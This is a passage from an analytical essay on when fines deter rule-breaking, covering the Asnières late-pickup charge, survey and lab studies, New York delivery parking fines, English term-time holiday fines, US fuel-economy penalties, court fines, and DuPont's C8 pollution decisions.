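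In 2013 the centres recorded 1,156 late pickups, about 96 a month, which is roughly 40% below the estimate for 2012.

That estimate is weak because only 11 of the 32 centres had complete records for 2012. Those centres counted 659 late pickups, which Deschamps and Pénin scaled up to 1,917 for the whole town. Centres that keep good records may not be typical. But the same 11 centres had 157 late pickups between January and May 2013, and scaling that up in the same way gives about 91 a month, close to the town's actual average for the year. So they look fairly typical, at least in 2013. The 2012 records could also undercount late pickups, because centre directors had less reason then to write down a delay that nobody would bill.

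Comparing the same 11 centres across the two years avoids the extrapolation. Their late pickups between January and May fell 42%, from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013. The five centres that were worst in 2012 accounted for the whole fall, dropping from 191 to 69. Late pickups at the other six rose from 80 to 88, and at one of them more than doubled, from 14 to 30. Some of the improvement in the worst five is probably just a return to normal after a bad year, but that doesn't explain why the total fell so much.

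Unlike Haifa, Asnières had no control group, because the town introduced the charge everywhere at once. From January 2013 it also required staff to record every late pickup and get a signature from whoever collected the child. Having to sign may have deterred some parents from coming late, regardless of the charge.

Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the way the town justified the charge, and the penalty itself, which rose with the delay and with income and was backed by the threat of exclusion. They say they cannot separate the effects of the money from those of the rest. The result is therefore consistent with each account of Haifa. The threat of exclusion left parents unsure what would happen to them, so they could not assume the charge was the worst they would face. The town's letter to families stressed the disruption to the staff's own family lives, which would have preserved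 the moral motive, and only two people wrote to protest. The charge was also high enough for many families that it might have worked without the threat or the letter.

The town had not excluded anyone when Deschamps and Pénin wrote. If the threat of exclusion was what reduced lateness, parents should eventually have noticed this and begun to test it, as parents in Haifa apparently did within a month. The monthly totals show no sign of that. Some of the largest falls came late in the year, including 61% in October and 53% in November. However, the average length of a delay gradually rose between January and May 2013 and ended above its 2012 average, so some parents may have been coming later rather than more often.

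### Surveys on daycare and tax

Metcalf and colleagues tried to separate contractual concerns from social ones by asking people about them. They turned the Haifa experiment into a short story and recruited respondents through MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents imagined being a parent and reported how they would behave. They anticipated less lateness when there was a fine.

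A second survey asked about reporting income for tax, the example that Gneezy and Rustichini had raised but not tested. In both surveys, respondents faced either one of two fines or an appeal to social norms. Fines reduced breaches in both surveys, and respondents expected other people to react the same way. When the fine ended, they returned to their original answers. Their stated reasons did not change in the way that either explanation of the Haifa results requires. Fines did not shift their worries about an incomplete contract in the expected direction, and there was very little sign that fines weakened social motives, although respondents did react to the appeals to norms.

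The survey is evidence against a general rule that small fines backfire, but it is weaker evidence about Haifa. People who imagine a fine may give the answer that seems sensible, without a tired child or a late meeting to deal with. A survey also leaves out the weeks in which parents learn what an owner will tolerate. Lateness in Haifa was slightly below its earlier level in the first week of the fine, so a study that ended then would also have found no backfiring. The survey result about reasons is the hardest to reconcile with the norm account, because a change in how people see late pickup should affect their answers even when the situation is imagined.

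### Paying before and paying after

Teixeira used real money and a simpler kind of bad behaviour. In a series of online games, 201 people could each take points from another participant, with 200 points worth £1. Everyone made ten decisions without a charge and the same ten with a charge of 100 points for taking any amount. For one group the charge was a fee, which they had to agree to pay before choosing an amount. For the other it was a fine, deducted from their total after they had chosen. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, so someone who cared only about the final amounts would have behaved the same way in either.

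A charge can make people take more without making them greedier. For example, a player who has 200 points and wants to end up equal with someone who has 800 will take 300 if there is no charge, leaving both with 500. If taking incurs a 100-point charge, he will take 350, leaving both with 450. To remove this effect, Teixeira compared each decision under a charge with one in which the player started with 100 fewer points and faced no charge. The table gives the results for these matched decisions.

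| | Fee, paid before taking | Fine, paid after taking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions in which the player took something, no charge | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| The same share with the charge | 64.6% | 75.1% |
| Change in the amount taken by players who still took | +25 points | +15 points |
| Change in the average amount over all decisions | −28 points | −6 points (not significant) |

Both the fee and the fine reduced the number of people who took anything, but the fee reduced it more. Those who still took something took more than before. With the fine, the two changes roughly cancelled out.

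The fee and the fine had different effects mostly among players who started out richer than the other person. About 60% of these players took something when taking was free, about half did so under the fine, and about a third under the fee. Players who started out much poorer nearly always took something, whatever the charge.

Teixeira attributes the fall in the number of takers partly to crowding in, and the rise in the amounts taken to crowding out. Participants' views of what others would think fit this interpretation. With a charge in place, they rated taking anything as less acceptable, but taking a large amount as more acceptable. These shifts explained part of the change in behaviour but none of the difference between the fee and the fine.

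Other explanations are possible. The fee group had to say whether they wanted to pay for the chance to take points, and that extra moment to think may have mattered more than when they paid. The instructions called both charges a "price", so the experiment does not compare a price with a punishment. The figures for people who still took points may also be too high. Teixeira selected decisions in which a player took something under the charge, and he seems to have compared them with that player's uncharged decisions even if the player took nothing in those. Players who took points in some rounds and not in others, more or less at random, would then appear greedier under the charge.

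If the rise is real, flat fines have another drawback, because some people who decide to pay may break the rule by more than they would have without the fine, to get their money's worth. Gneezy and Rustichini counted how many parents were late in Haifa but not by how many minutes, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened there. In Asnières, where the fine rose with each extra quarter-hour, the average delay from January to May was 12.9 minutes, slightly shorter than the 14 minutes of a year earlier.

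### Punishment or compensation

In *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*, Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) told participants about a fine for arriving late, describing it to some as compensation and to others as punishment. They also varied whether the fine would be paid in private or in public, and recorded when participants arrived. Participants were more punctual than people who faced no fine when the fine was described as punishment, but not when it was described as compensation. They were also more punctual when payment was public, but not when it was private. In a second study, which used imagined scenarios, the punitive fine weakened people's sense that the breach was immoral less than the compensatory fine did.

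That result is hard to explain if people care only about how much they will pay. It favours the explanation based on norms. However, describing a fine as punitive may also suggest that the organiser is stricter, and paying in public adds embarrassment, which Becker would count as part of the penalty. The compensatory fine failed to improve punctuality, a milder failure than in Haifa, where lateness doubled.

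Data from a laboratory experiment by Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) similarly fit the idea that monetary punishment is a relatively poor way to communicate that an act is wrong. An authority that fines people may therefore have to express its disapproval separately. The Haifa centres put up a short notice and added the fine to the monthly bill. Asnières also used the monthly bill, and the councillor responsible for children told residents that the aim was not to punish them financially. But in the same sentence she called on parents who were always late to take responsibility and respect the staff, so the charge was hard to mistake for an offer of extra childcare.

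## Fines paid as a routine charge by drivers, parents and carmakers

It was puzzling that more parents in Haifa came late once they were fined for it. People's responses to many other fines can be explained without a theory about guilt or unwritten agreements. Delivery firms in New York, parents in England and carmakers in the United States have repeatedly broken rules and paid the fines, knowing roughly what they would owe, because breaking the rules was worth more to them than the fine. Becker's inequality predicts this even if nobody's sense of right and wrong has changed.

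### Parking tickets in New York

Delivery drivers in New York often have nowhere legal to stop near the customer. In Post & Parcel's *Trafficking in Parking Tickets*, a UPS driver leaning on a no-standing sign asks whether he is supposed to park six blocks away. Another driver in Post & Parcel's *Delivery firms rack up parking tickets* got four tickets in one day and said he never had a day without one.

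Since 2004 New York City has run the Stipulated Fine Program for firms that make deliveries or service calls. Firms that join give up the right to contest tickets in return for a set fine for each type of violation, usually less than the amount on the ticket. The city bases most of these rates on the outcomes of tickets that other firms contest. According to the New York City Department of Finance's *Department of Finance Announces Changes to Stipulated Fine Program* (2022), judges had upheld 58% of contested double-parking tickets over a year. The full fine was $115, so a contested ticket cost an average of about 0.58 × 115 = $67. The city set the rate at $65, so firms in the programme pay about the same as they would on average by contesting, without the uncertainty.

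Streetsblog NYC's *FedEx in Your Bike Lane* (2018) reported that firms in the programme paid nothing for standing in a commercial meter zone, a $115 violation for everyone else, until the city set their rate at $35. Their fine for standing in a truck loading zone, normally $95, stayed at zero.

The table's annual totals come from Rosenberg's *How Does the City Collect Parking Fines from Delivery Companies* and the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025). The figures up to 2018 cover tickets that firms paid, and include a smaller programme for other businesses. Later figures cover all tickets issued, but only to firms in the Stipulated Fine Program.

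| Fiscal year | Tickets | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 832,500 | $54.6 million |
| 2015 | 986,600 | $61.5 million |
| 2018 | 678,100 | $51.0 million |
| 2024 | 682,999 | $46.0 million |
| 2025 | 729,267 | $52.8 million |

UPS paid the most in 2018, with $14.4 million in fines for 254,868 tickets, or about 700 tickets a day at an average of $57 each. Ten firms paid about three-quarters of the programme's revenue.

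The firms plan for these payments. They sign up in advance and, according to the New York City Department of Finance enrolment form, receive a weekly consolidated statement of their tickets. Miller (2026), in *Stipulated Fine and Commercial Abatement Programs*, told the city on behalf of the Trucking Association of New York that many members rely on the set rates to manage compliance in an "efficient and predictable manner". In fiscal 2025 the city took 22% off the face value of participants' tickets and collected more than 99% of the rest.

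To see why a firm might pay, suppose that a driver stops illegally 20 times in a day and gets four tickets at $65. Each illegal stop costs $13 on average. If parking legally would take an extra 20 minutes each time, and the driver and van cost $45 an hour, each illegal stop saves $15. The firm comes out $2 ahead per stop, or $40 a day. At the full $115 per ticket, each illegal stop would cost $23 and the firm would do better to park legally, if it could find a space. (The stops, minutes and hourly cost are invented.)

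The rates do not rise with repeat offences, so a firm's ten-thousandth double-parking ticket costs as much as its first. A firm loses the discount on a ticket if it takes more than 45 days to pay, and the city removes it from the programme if its overdue judgments exceed $350. The New York City Department of Finance's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2026) also lets a firm with more than 500 outstanding tickets settle them all at the reduced rates once a year. A firm that pays promptly can keep parking illegally indefinitely, so by Cooter's test the fines are much closer to a price than a sanction.

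The New York City Department of Finance denies that the programme encourages violations, since it charges firms what they would pay on average if they contested their fines. This is right about the fines themselves, but it leaves out the work of contesting them, which firms in the programme avoid. A consultant quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *A ‘Fine’ Mess* (2024) pointed out that firms outside the programme need time receipts and other evidence to show that a double-parked driver was making a quick delivery.

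The consultant also noted that double parking made up 8.3% of tickets for firms in the programme and 3.5% for firms outside it. This is weak evidence that the discount causes double parking, because firms whose drivers often double-park have more reason to join, and the share also depends on how many tickets a firm gets for other violations.

### Term-time holidays in England

In England, councils can fine parents who take children out of school for a holiday without permission. The Department for Education's *Parental responsibility measures* (2026) counted 459,288 of these penalty notices in the 2024/25 school year, up from 443,322 the year before and 288,239 in 2018/19. Holidays accounted for 93% of all penalty notices for absence.

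A notice costs £80 if the parent pays within 21 days and £160 after that. If the parent has not paid after 28 days, the council must prosecute or withdraw the notice. Councils charge each parent for each child, according to BBC News' *Number of term-time school holiday fines hits another record high*, so the total grows quickly with family size.

Take two parents with two children, who can book a week abroad for £2,400 in June or £3,400 in August. These prices are assumed, but the fines are real:

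| | First term-time holiday | Second within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on the holiday | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Notices | 2 parents × 2 children = 4 | 4 |
| Amount per notice | £80 | £160 |
| Total fine | £320 | £640 |
| Left after paying | £680 | £360 |

The family saves money both times, even if the council is certain to fine them. If there were only a 70% chance of the first fine, its expected cost would drop to £224. If they missed the 21-day deadline, they would pay £640 in fines for the first holiday and still save £360. But if the August price were only £300 higher, even the first fine would exceed the saving.

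The fine also affects families differently depending on how many parents and children they have, because each parent is fined for each child, while the saving is per traveller. One parent travelling with one child pays £80, or £40 per traveller. Two parents with three children pay £480, or £96 per traveller. If each traveller saves £90 by going in June, the first family gains £100 and the second loses £30.

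The £160 second notice is part of a system of escalating penalties that the government introduced in August 2024, when it also raised the basic fine from £60 to £80. The higher amount applies if the same parent gets a second notice for the same child within three years. The council can't issue a third notice in that period and has to consider other action, such as prosecution. For the family in the example, the escalation matters mainly at the third holiday, when they would face a possible court case instead of another fine of a known amount. But if they take a term-time holiday only once every four years, they will pay £320 each time and never get a £160 notice.

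It is hard to tell whether the ladder has reduced term-time holidays. Holiday notices rose by 4% in its first year, after rising by 24% the year before. The slowdown could be a deterrent effect, or the recovery in travel after the pandemic may have ended. At the same time, the government replaced each council's own policy on when to consider a fine with a national threshold. Schools Week's *Absence fines level out after post-Covid surge* reported that penalty notices for all kinds of absence rose by 53% in the north-east and fell by up to 16% in four other regions. Parents' habits are unlikely to have changed so differently between regions, so much of this variation probably comes from how councils applied the new rules.

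Few families had time to incur more than one fine in that first year. The Department for Education recorded 9,972 second notices, about 2% of the total, and 148 prosecutions of parents who had reached the two-notice limit. Both numbers may be too low, because councils did not have to answer every question. A family fined in autumn 2024 will face the higher charge for a second notice until autumn 2027, so later counts will be a better measure of repeat fines.

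Most parents who receive a penalty notice treat it much like a bill. Parents paid 77% of notices within 28 days, and 93% of those payments came within the first 21 days, when the amount is lower. Councils prosecuted parents for not paying another 6%. Pepe Di'Iasio, who leads a union of school leaders, told Schools Week that fines are not much of a deterrent compared with the price of travel in the school holidays, and he wants the government to limit holiday price rises instead. In Becker's terms, that would reduce the gain from the breach without changing the penalty.

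However, the number of fines shows only how many parents were not deterred. England has about 7.4 million pupils, and councils issued roughly six holiday notices for every hundred of them, often two for the same child, so most families did not receive one. Some of those families would never have considered a term-time holiday, while others may have booked for August instead because of the fine. Nobody counts that second group, so the fine could deter many parents even when a record number of fines are issued.

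### Fuel economy in the United States

American carmakers have to meet a standard for the average fuel economy of the vehicles they sell in a year. For decades a carmaker that missed it could pay a civil penalty instead. According to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars*, the rate in 2024 was $17 per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard:

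penalty = $17 × (shortfall in miles per gallon ÷ 0.1) × number of vehicles

A carmaker that sold 100,000 vehicles and missed the fuel-economy standard by one mile per gallon would owe $17 × 10 × 100,000 = $17 million, or $170 per vehicle.

The fine rises in proportion to both the shortfall and the number of cars. It lacks the jump at the legal standard that Cooter described, so a carmaker just below the standard pays only a little more if it falls slightly further short.

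Suppose closing the gap would cost the carmaker $300 per vehicle in better engines and lighter parts. It would have to spend $30 million to avoid a $17 million penalty, so it pays the penalty. If closing the gap cost only $100 per vehicle, it would improve the cars.

Carmakers that missed the standard had a third option, which was to buy credits from those that beat it. If another firm offered enough credits to cover the shortfall for $12 million, the carmaker in the example would save $5 million compared with paying the $17 million penalty. It would never pay more than $17 million for the credits, so the penalty set a ceiling on their price. Some emissions-trading schemes have no such ceiling, because a company that pays the penalty must still hand over the missing permits.

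Several carmakers paid fuel economy penalties for years, and the industry's total for model years 2011 to 2020 came to more than $1.1 billion. CarSifu's *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* reported that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid nearly $400 million for 2016 to 2019 and another $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020. General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. Shepardson reported that the regulator projected in 2023 that its proposed new standards would lead to $14 billion in fines through 2032, including $6.5 billion for General Motors. That forecast makes sense only if the regulator expected carmakers to compare the penalty with the cost of compliance and often choose the penalty.

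The penalty may still have affected the carmakers that paid it. A carmaker that pays for missing the standard by one mile per gallon might have missed it by three if there had been no penalty. Buying credits also gives money to firms that make more efficient cars. Tesla earned $2.8 billion in 2024 from selling regulatory credits, though that total includes credits from other schemes and countries.

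In July 2025 Congress set the maximum penalty for missing fuel economy standards to $0.00. The standards remain in force, as Sidley notes, so a carmaker that misses them still breaks a rule but owes nothing. The regulator then told carmakers that it would not collect penalties for model years from 2022 onward. In *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025), Safe Climate Campaign expected Ford, General Motors and Stellantis to benefit most, because their fleets tend to have the worst fuel economy.

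With the penalty at zero, the ceiling on credit prices is also zero, and a carmaker that looks only at its costs has no reason to buy credits. The credit market was already in trouble. Catenaa's *Stellantis Paid Over $190 Million In US Fuel Economy Penalties* reported that the electric-vehicle maker Rivian could not complete $100 million in credit sales because the regulator had not processed the paperwork for model years from 2022 onwards. If carmakers saw the standard as an obligation in its own right, they should keep trying to meet it without a penalty. The fuel economy of their cars over the next few years will be a fairly good test, although petrol prices and state rules also affect it.

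### Would larger fines have worked?

In all three cases the obvious remedy is to raise the fine until it exceeds the gain. The family in the example would book its holiday in August if each notice cost £300, because four would cost £1,200. But this reasoning holds only if people know the amount and can pay it, which is more likely to be true of UPS than of many people in a criminal court.

Finlay, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Criminal Financial Sanctions*, studied nine increases in the fines and fees that defendants owed in Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin. The increases ranged from $17 to $6,000 and on average added $492, roughly doubling what a defendant owed. Most applied to anyone convicted on or after a certain date. In Florida, for example, someone convicted of a misdemeanour on 30 June 2004 avoided a $65 charge that someone convicted the next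 day had to pay. People convicted just before and just after such a date should be otherwise alike, so any sudden difference in what they did afterwards can be put down to the extra money they owed.

Finlay and colleagues followed these people for up to ten years and found that those who owed more had 0.004 more convictions a year, a 1.9% increase that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 fewer convictions a year to 0.01 more, which rules out all but a tiny reduction in reoffending. Earnings did not change noticeably either. The results were similar for small and large increases in the amount owed, and for places that did and did not suspend driving licences for non-payment.

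This is strong evidence against the idea that paying more for one offence makes a person commit fewer afterwards. It is weaker evidence about whether the threat of a larger fine deters people. Once the new amounts were in force, people on both sides of the date faced the same higher fine for their next offence, so comparing them cannot detect a deterrent that affected both groups equally. Finlay and colleagues also report no change in how often the general population committed the targeted offences. That bears more directly on the threat, but few people are likely to know that a court surcharge has gone up by $65 until they have to pay it.

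Many defendants did not pay. In the three cases with payment records, raising the amount owed did not raise the amount paid, and may have reduced it. Court clerks in Florida expected to collect only 9% of the financial penalties imposed for felonies. At that rate, adding $1,000 to a fine adds about $90 to what the average offender pays. Offenders who cannot pay still face consequences such as late fees, arrest warrants and the loss of a driving licence. But these come later and are harder to predict than a bill, so they are a poor substitute for a fine that people weigh in advance.

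In Texas, some defendants who were white or had higher incomes responded to the increase by moving their hearings to a date before the new fees took effect. They evidently knew about the increase and cared about it, but found rescheduling an easier way to avoid it than obeying the law. Finlay and colleagues removed the 60 days around the start of the new fees from the Texas comparisons so that this rescheduling would not distort their results.

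New York's parking rates offer some evidence in the other direction. In 2022 the city raised the programme's rate for double parking from $35 to $65, and by 2024 it was $80. Before the first increase, participants had received more than 120,000 double-parking tickets, according to the New York City Department of Finance. In fiscal 2024 they received 57,084, according to Streetsblog NYC. The city seems to have assumed that firms would double-park as often as before, because it forecast an extra $3.6 million in revenue from the first increase, which is exactly $30 on each of 120,000 tickets.

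A fall of more than half is consistent with the higher rate deterring firms, but the number of tickets also depends on how many officers are looking, and the city did not say what period the 120,000 covered. UPS's total also seems to have risen after an earlier general increase in rates, in December 2018. It had 254,868 tickets in fiscal 2018, and FreightWaves' *UPS hit with $22M in NYC parking fines* (2020) gives 348,890 for 2019, though the two sources may count tickets differently. A clean test would compare similar streets or firms with and without the increase.

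### Flat fines and income

A flat fine takes a larger share of a poor person's income, but whether it deters poor people while rich people pay it and carry on depends on what people gain from breaking the rule.

When breaking a rule saves time, a fixed fine usually deters low earners more than high earners. Suppose speeding would save two drivers 20 minutes each, and both value their time at what they earn. The time saved is worth £5 to the driver who earns £15 an hour and £50 to the one who earns £150 an hour. With a 1 in 10 chance of an £80 fine, the expected penalty is £8, so the first driver keeps to the limit and the second speeds.

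Income matters much less when the gain is money. A family that takes its holiday in June keeps £680 after paying the fine, whatever the parents earn. A poorer family may even have more reason to go in June, because the alternative could be no holiday at all. Having to find £320 within three weeks might still put them off, but families can set that money aside from what they saved on the holiday.

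One remedy is to make the fine depend on income. Finland, the best-known example, uses day-fines for more serious speeding. The authorities set the number of day-fines by the seriousness of the offence, and the value of each by the driver's income. If an offence carries 12 day-fines, a driver whose day-fine is €20 owes €240, and one whose day-fine is €200 owes €2,400. In the speeding example, if the driver who earns ten times as much faced a fine ten times as large, her expected penalty would rise from £8 to £80, which is more than the £50 she gains, so both drivers would slow down.

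Income-based fines could backfire for term-time holidays. Councils would have to charge well-off families more than £1,000 to outweigh the saving in the example. But if they cut the total for a low-income family from £320 to £100, that family would keep £900 of its saving instead of £680 and have more reason to go. Income-based fines make the burden more equal, which may be reason enough to have them, but they equalise deterrence only if the gain from the breach also rises with income.

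A heavier burden does not always change behaviour either. In the study of American court fines, the same increases took the largest share of income from the poorest defendants. The quarter with the lowest predicted incomes had 0.007 more convictions a year, a rise of 4.7%, though they should have reoffended less if burden relative to income were what mattered. Finlay and colleagues consider the rise modest, and it could be due to chance because they tested many subgroups. An income-based fine might have done better simply because more of these defendants could have paid it.

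In New York City's *Written Public Comments Submitted to the Department of Finance* (2026), one resident proposed a discount programme for individuals, perhaps with fines on a sliding scale based on the previous year's income. He thought some traffic fines probably do not deter people with high incomes, while parking fines can be disastrous for people with low incomes. The city replied that the proposal was outside the scope of the rule it was writing. Asnières did tie its late-pickup charge to income, but nobody can separate the effect of that from the effects of the town's other changes.

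Large companies can also absorb fines that would strain smaller ones. Miller warned that smaller trucking firms, which often have no compliance staff and little spare cash, could lose their discount over a minor delay in payment and owe the full fine. Partly in response, the city lowered the number of outstanding tickets a firm needs before it can settle them in bulk, so that more small and mid-sized fleets could qualify.

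## When breaking a rule is worth the fine to a company

Few people would blame UPS's managers for treating parking fines as a running cost. But American legal scholars have disagreed for more than forty years about whether managers may reason the same way about pollution, competition or safety rules.

### Should managers treat fines as prices?

Easterbrook and Fischel (1982) argued in a footnote that managers may, and should, break economic regulations when doing so is profitable. Their article, *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, was about companies that try to fend off a takeover by suing the bidder under competition law. They thought managers brought these suits to protect their own positions, and that managers were not free to pursue their own ideas of the public interest at investors' expense. They denied that managers have an ethical duty to obey regulatory laws just because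 the laws exist, and argued that the penalty Congress sets shows how much it wants companies to sacrifice to comply. They did not extend this argument to crimes such as violence. Mokhiber, in *Rotten to the Core*, a polemic against the two professors, illustrates their view with a FedEx truck that double-parks to make a delivery.

Becker's model supports advising managers to break a rule when the company's gain exceeds the expected penalty, if that penalty equals the harm. Real penalties seldom meet this condition. Legislatures set fines at round numbers and leave them unchanged for decades, and prosecutors settle for less. If a fine equals the harm but the authority detects only one breach in ten, the expected penalty is a tenth of the harm. A manager who follows the advice will then break the rule whenever the company gains more than that.

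Corporate law also discourages companies from treating fines as prices. *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2018) points out that American states charter companies only for lawful purposes. Directors who knowingly break the law lose the protection of the business judgment rule, under which courts normally decline to second-guess honest business decisions.

Williams (1998), in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency*, attacked the idea that companies may buy their way out of legal duties, which she called "law-as-price". Critics like her see a statute as a public decision about how companies must behave, and the penalty as support for that decision. A legislature that limits a factory to 100 tonnes of waste has already weighed the factory's costs against the damage. A manager who repeats the calculation counting only her own company's profits overrules legislators who had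 to consider everyone.

Legislatures sometimes sell exemptions, which weakens the case for a strict duty to comply. For decades, Congress let carmakers pay for missing the fuel-economy standard, and a carmaker that paid in full arguably did not defy Congress. A strict duty can also be unfair to the companies that honour it, as *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* argues for markets where compliance is expensive, competition is tight and rivals accept light penalties as a cost of doing business. The duty is also hard to enforce, because the right to sue directors over unlawful decisions belongs to shareholders, who may have profited from those decisions.

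I think Williams is right about rules that protect people from serious harm, and Easterbrook and Fischel are right about rules the authority would be content to see broken as long as the company pays the fine. Outsiders rarely see the documents that would show whether managers actually reason this way.

### DuPont and C8

DuPont is an exception. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's decisions about C8 from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits. C8 (also called PFOA) helped to stabilise the reaction that produces Teflon. From 1951 to 2013, a DuPont plant in West Virginia released it into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills.

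DuPont's toxicologist found in the early 1960s that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and by the end of the decade DuPont knew that C8 does not break down in the environment or leave the body easily. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had eye and nostril defects. It moved women out of the C8 unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant and found C8 in it.

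Executives met that May to consider whether to stop using C8, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They chose to carry on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales put a 1984 value on each part of the choice.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits at risk if DuPont gave up C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
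| Health costs to 70,000 people nearby (a deliberately low estimate) | $369 million |
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal bill that DuPont had paid by 2017 | about $100 million |

The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million and prevented much of at least $369 million in harm, so it was worth buying from society's point of view. For DuPont, though, the comparison was between the cost of the incinerator and the legal bill.

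That bill came to more than $1.1 billion, unadjusted for inflation. In 2005, DuPont settled a class action over drinking water for a reported $107 million and agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million. That year it also paid the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for failing to disclose what it knew. In 2017 it paid $670 million to settle about 3,500 personal injury claims.

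But a company that expects to pay a dollar in the distant future needs to set aside much less than a dollar now, because it can invest the money in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales assume a return of 9.8% a year, the rate on short-term US government debt in 1984. A payment due in t years then has a present value of

payment ÷ 1.098^t

Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the payments of about $474 million in 2005 were worth $66 million, and the $670 million paid in 2017 was worth $31 million. Together they come to about $97 million, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million. A billion dollars paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth only $46 million in 1984, so they are wrong to also describe their result as a $1 billion sanction in 2017 being worth $100 million in 1984. Their total is higher because DuPont paid a good part of the bill twelve years earlier.

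A risk-neutral company would buy the incinerator only if it cost less than the legal bill it expected to avoid:

18.8 < p × 100

So if DuPont thought it had less than about a 19% chance of being caught and made to pay, polluting was more profitable, even if it foresaw the exact size of the bill.

The 19% threshold is a rough estimate. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and $18.8 million is roughly the cost of running it for ever. Running it only until 2013 would have cost about $15 million, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. The threshold also falls if the legal bill includes a 2023 settlement, in which DuPont and two companies that had inherited parts of its business agreed to pay American water systems $1.185 billion over C8 and related chemicals. That adds about $31 million in 1984 terms. But an incinerator could not have removed the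 C8 that DuPont had released since 1951. If it had avoided only half of the legal bill, the threshold would double to 38%.

### The chance of getting caught

Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put the probability below 19%, and give two kinds of evidence. The first is that companies were hiding many risks. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for risks they should have reported earlier, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

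DuPont's payments also depended on a chain of luck. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails about C8 because they had not realised that the other side could search them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazardous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The claimants' lawyers spent $70 million of the settlement on blood tests and interviews, and the resulting study of about 65,000 people linked C8 to six diseases. If four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

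I find the chain of four events less convincing than the amnesty figures. Almost any outcome looks improbable if you multiply the probabilities of the steps that led to it. The relevant risk for an executive in 1984 was being caught by any route, including a whistleblower, a curious regulator or a different lawyer. Two of the four events also raised the bill more than they raised the chance of detection.

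It is also unclear how much the executives foresaw. DuPont insiders called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", but Shapira and Zingales date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. The record of the 1984 meeting describes a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, and it leaves out important findings. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show anyone deciding to harm people. The documents also do not show anyone calculating the 19%. The case therefore shows that polluting could have been the profitable choice on reasonable assumptions, but not that DuPont polluted because it had made that calculation.

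### Delay, and who gained from it

A penalty deters less the later it is paid. If DuPont had faced the same payments ten years earlier, their 1984 value would have risen from $100 million to $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of detection was below 7.4%. For payments twenty years earlier, Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5%, but at their own interest rate the figures should be about $650 million and 2.9%. With either set of figures, bringing the payments forward by twenty years would have had the same effect as making them more than six times larger.

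DuPont had some control over the delay. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The company had set a guideline of 1 part per billion for C8 in the community's water. After measurements exceeded it, a team that DuPont and the state regulator had jointly appointed raised the acceptable level to 150 parts per billion.

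In hindsight, the decision left DuPont roughly $80 million worse off in 1984 terms, because it saved $18.8 million and paid about $100 million. This assumes the incinerator would have avoided the whole bill. The people in charge in 1984 did not bear that loss. Most board members belonged to an incentive plan that depended on the company's earnings, and executives held about 1.5 million share options. An incinerator would have reduced earnings immediately, while the large payments were more than twenty years away.

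By 2003, when the press began to take a serious interest, 19 of the 29 members of the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched decades of news coverage for the executives who had sent or received the documents, and found that journalists had linked only one of them to C8, the chief medical officer, whose side the business executives had overruled.

Fining managers personally may not solve this, because a company can adjust their pay in response. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that designs its manager's contract to maximise profit after fines. To use invented figures, suppose a breach would earn the company $10 million and the manager owns 1% of the shares, so she would gain $100,000. An expected personal fine of $150,000 would deter her. If the company raises her stake to 2%,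 she gains $200,000 and goes ahead. The company can also insure her against the fine or promise to reimburse her.

Directors who reward profit will tend to arrive at contracts of this kind if breaking the rule produces the profit, even if nobody on the board intends the misconduct. But this result comes from a model that assumes shareholders want the most profitable contract whatever the source of the profit, and Admati and colleagues do not measure how often companies raise pay in response to fines.

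### When has a company absorbed a fine?

Comparing a fine with the company's revenue, as newspapers often do, is a poor way to judge whether the fine is too small, because most of a large company's revenue has nothing to do with the breach. A supermarket chain with sales of $50 billion might save $200,000 by skipping safety checks on its lifts. A $5 million fine would be only 0.01% of its revenue but 25 times its gain, so skipping the checks would not be worth the risk if the chance of being caught was much above 4%. A small firm that makes all its money from an illegal product could be fined a fifth of its revenue and still make a profit.

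It is better to compare the penalty with the company's profit from the breach. The company came out ahead if the profit exceeded the penalty it paid, but whether the breach was worth attempting depends on the penalty it could expect beforehand. DuPont did not profit by more than it paid, though its profit may well have exceeded the expected penalty.

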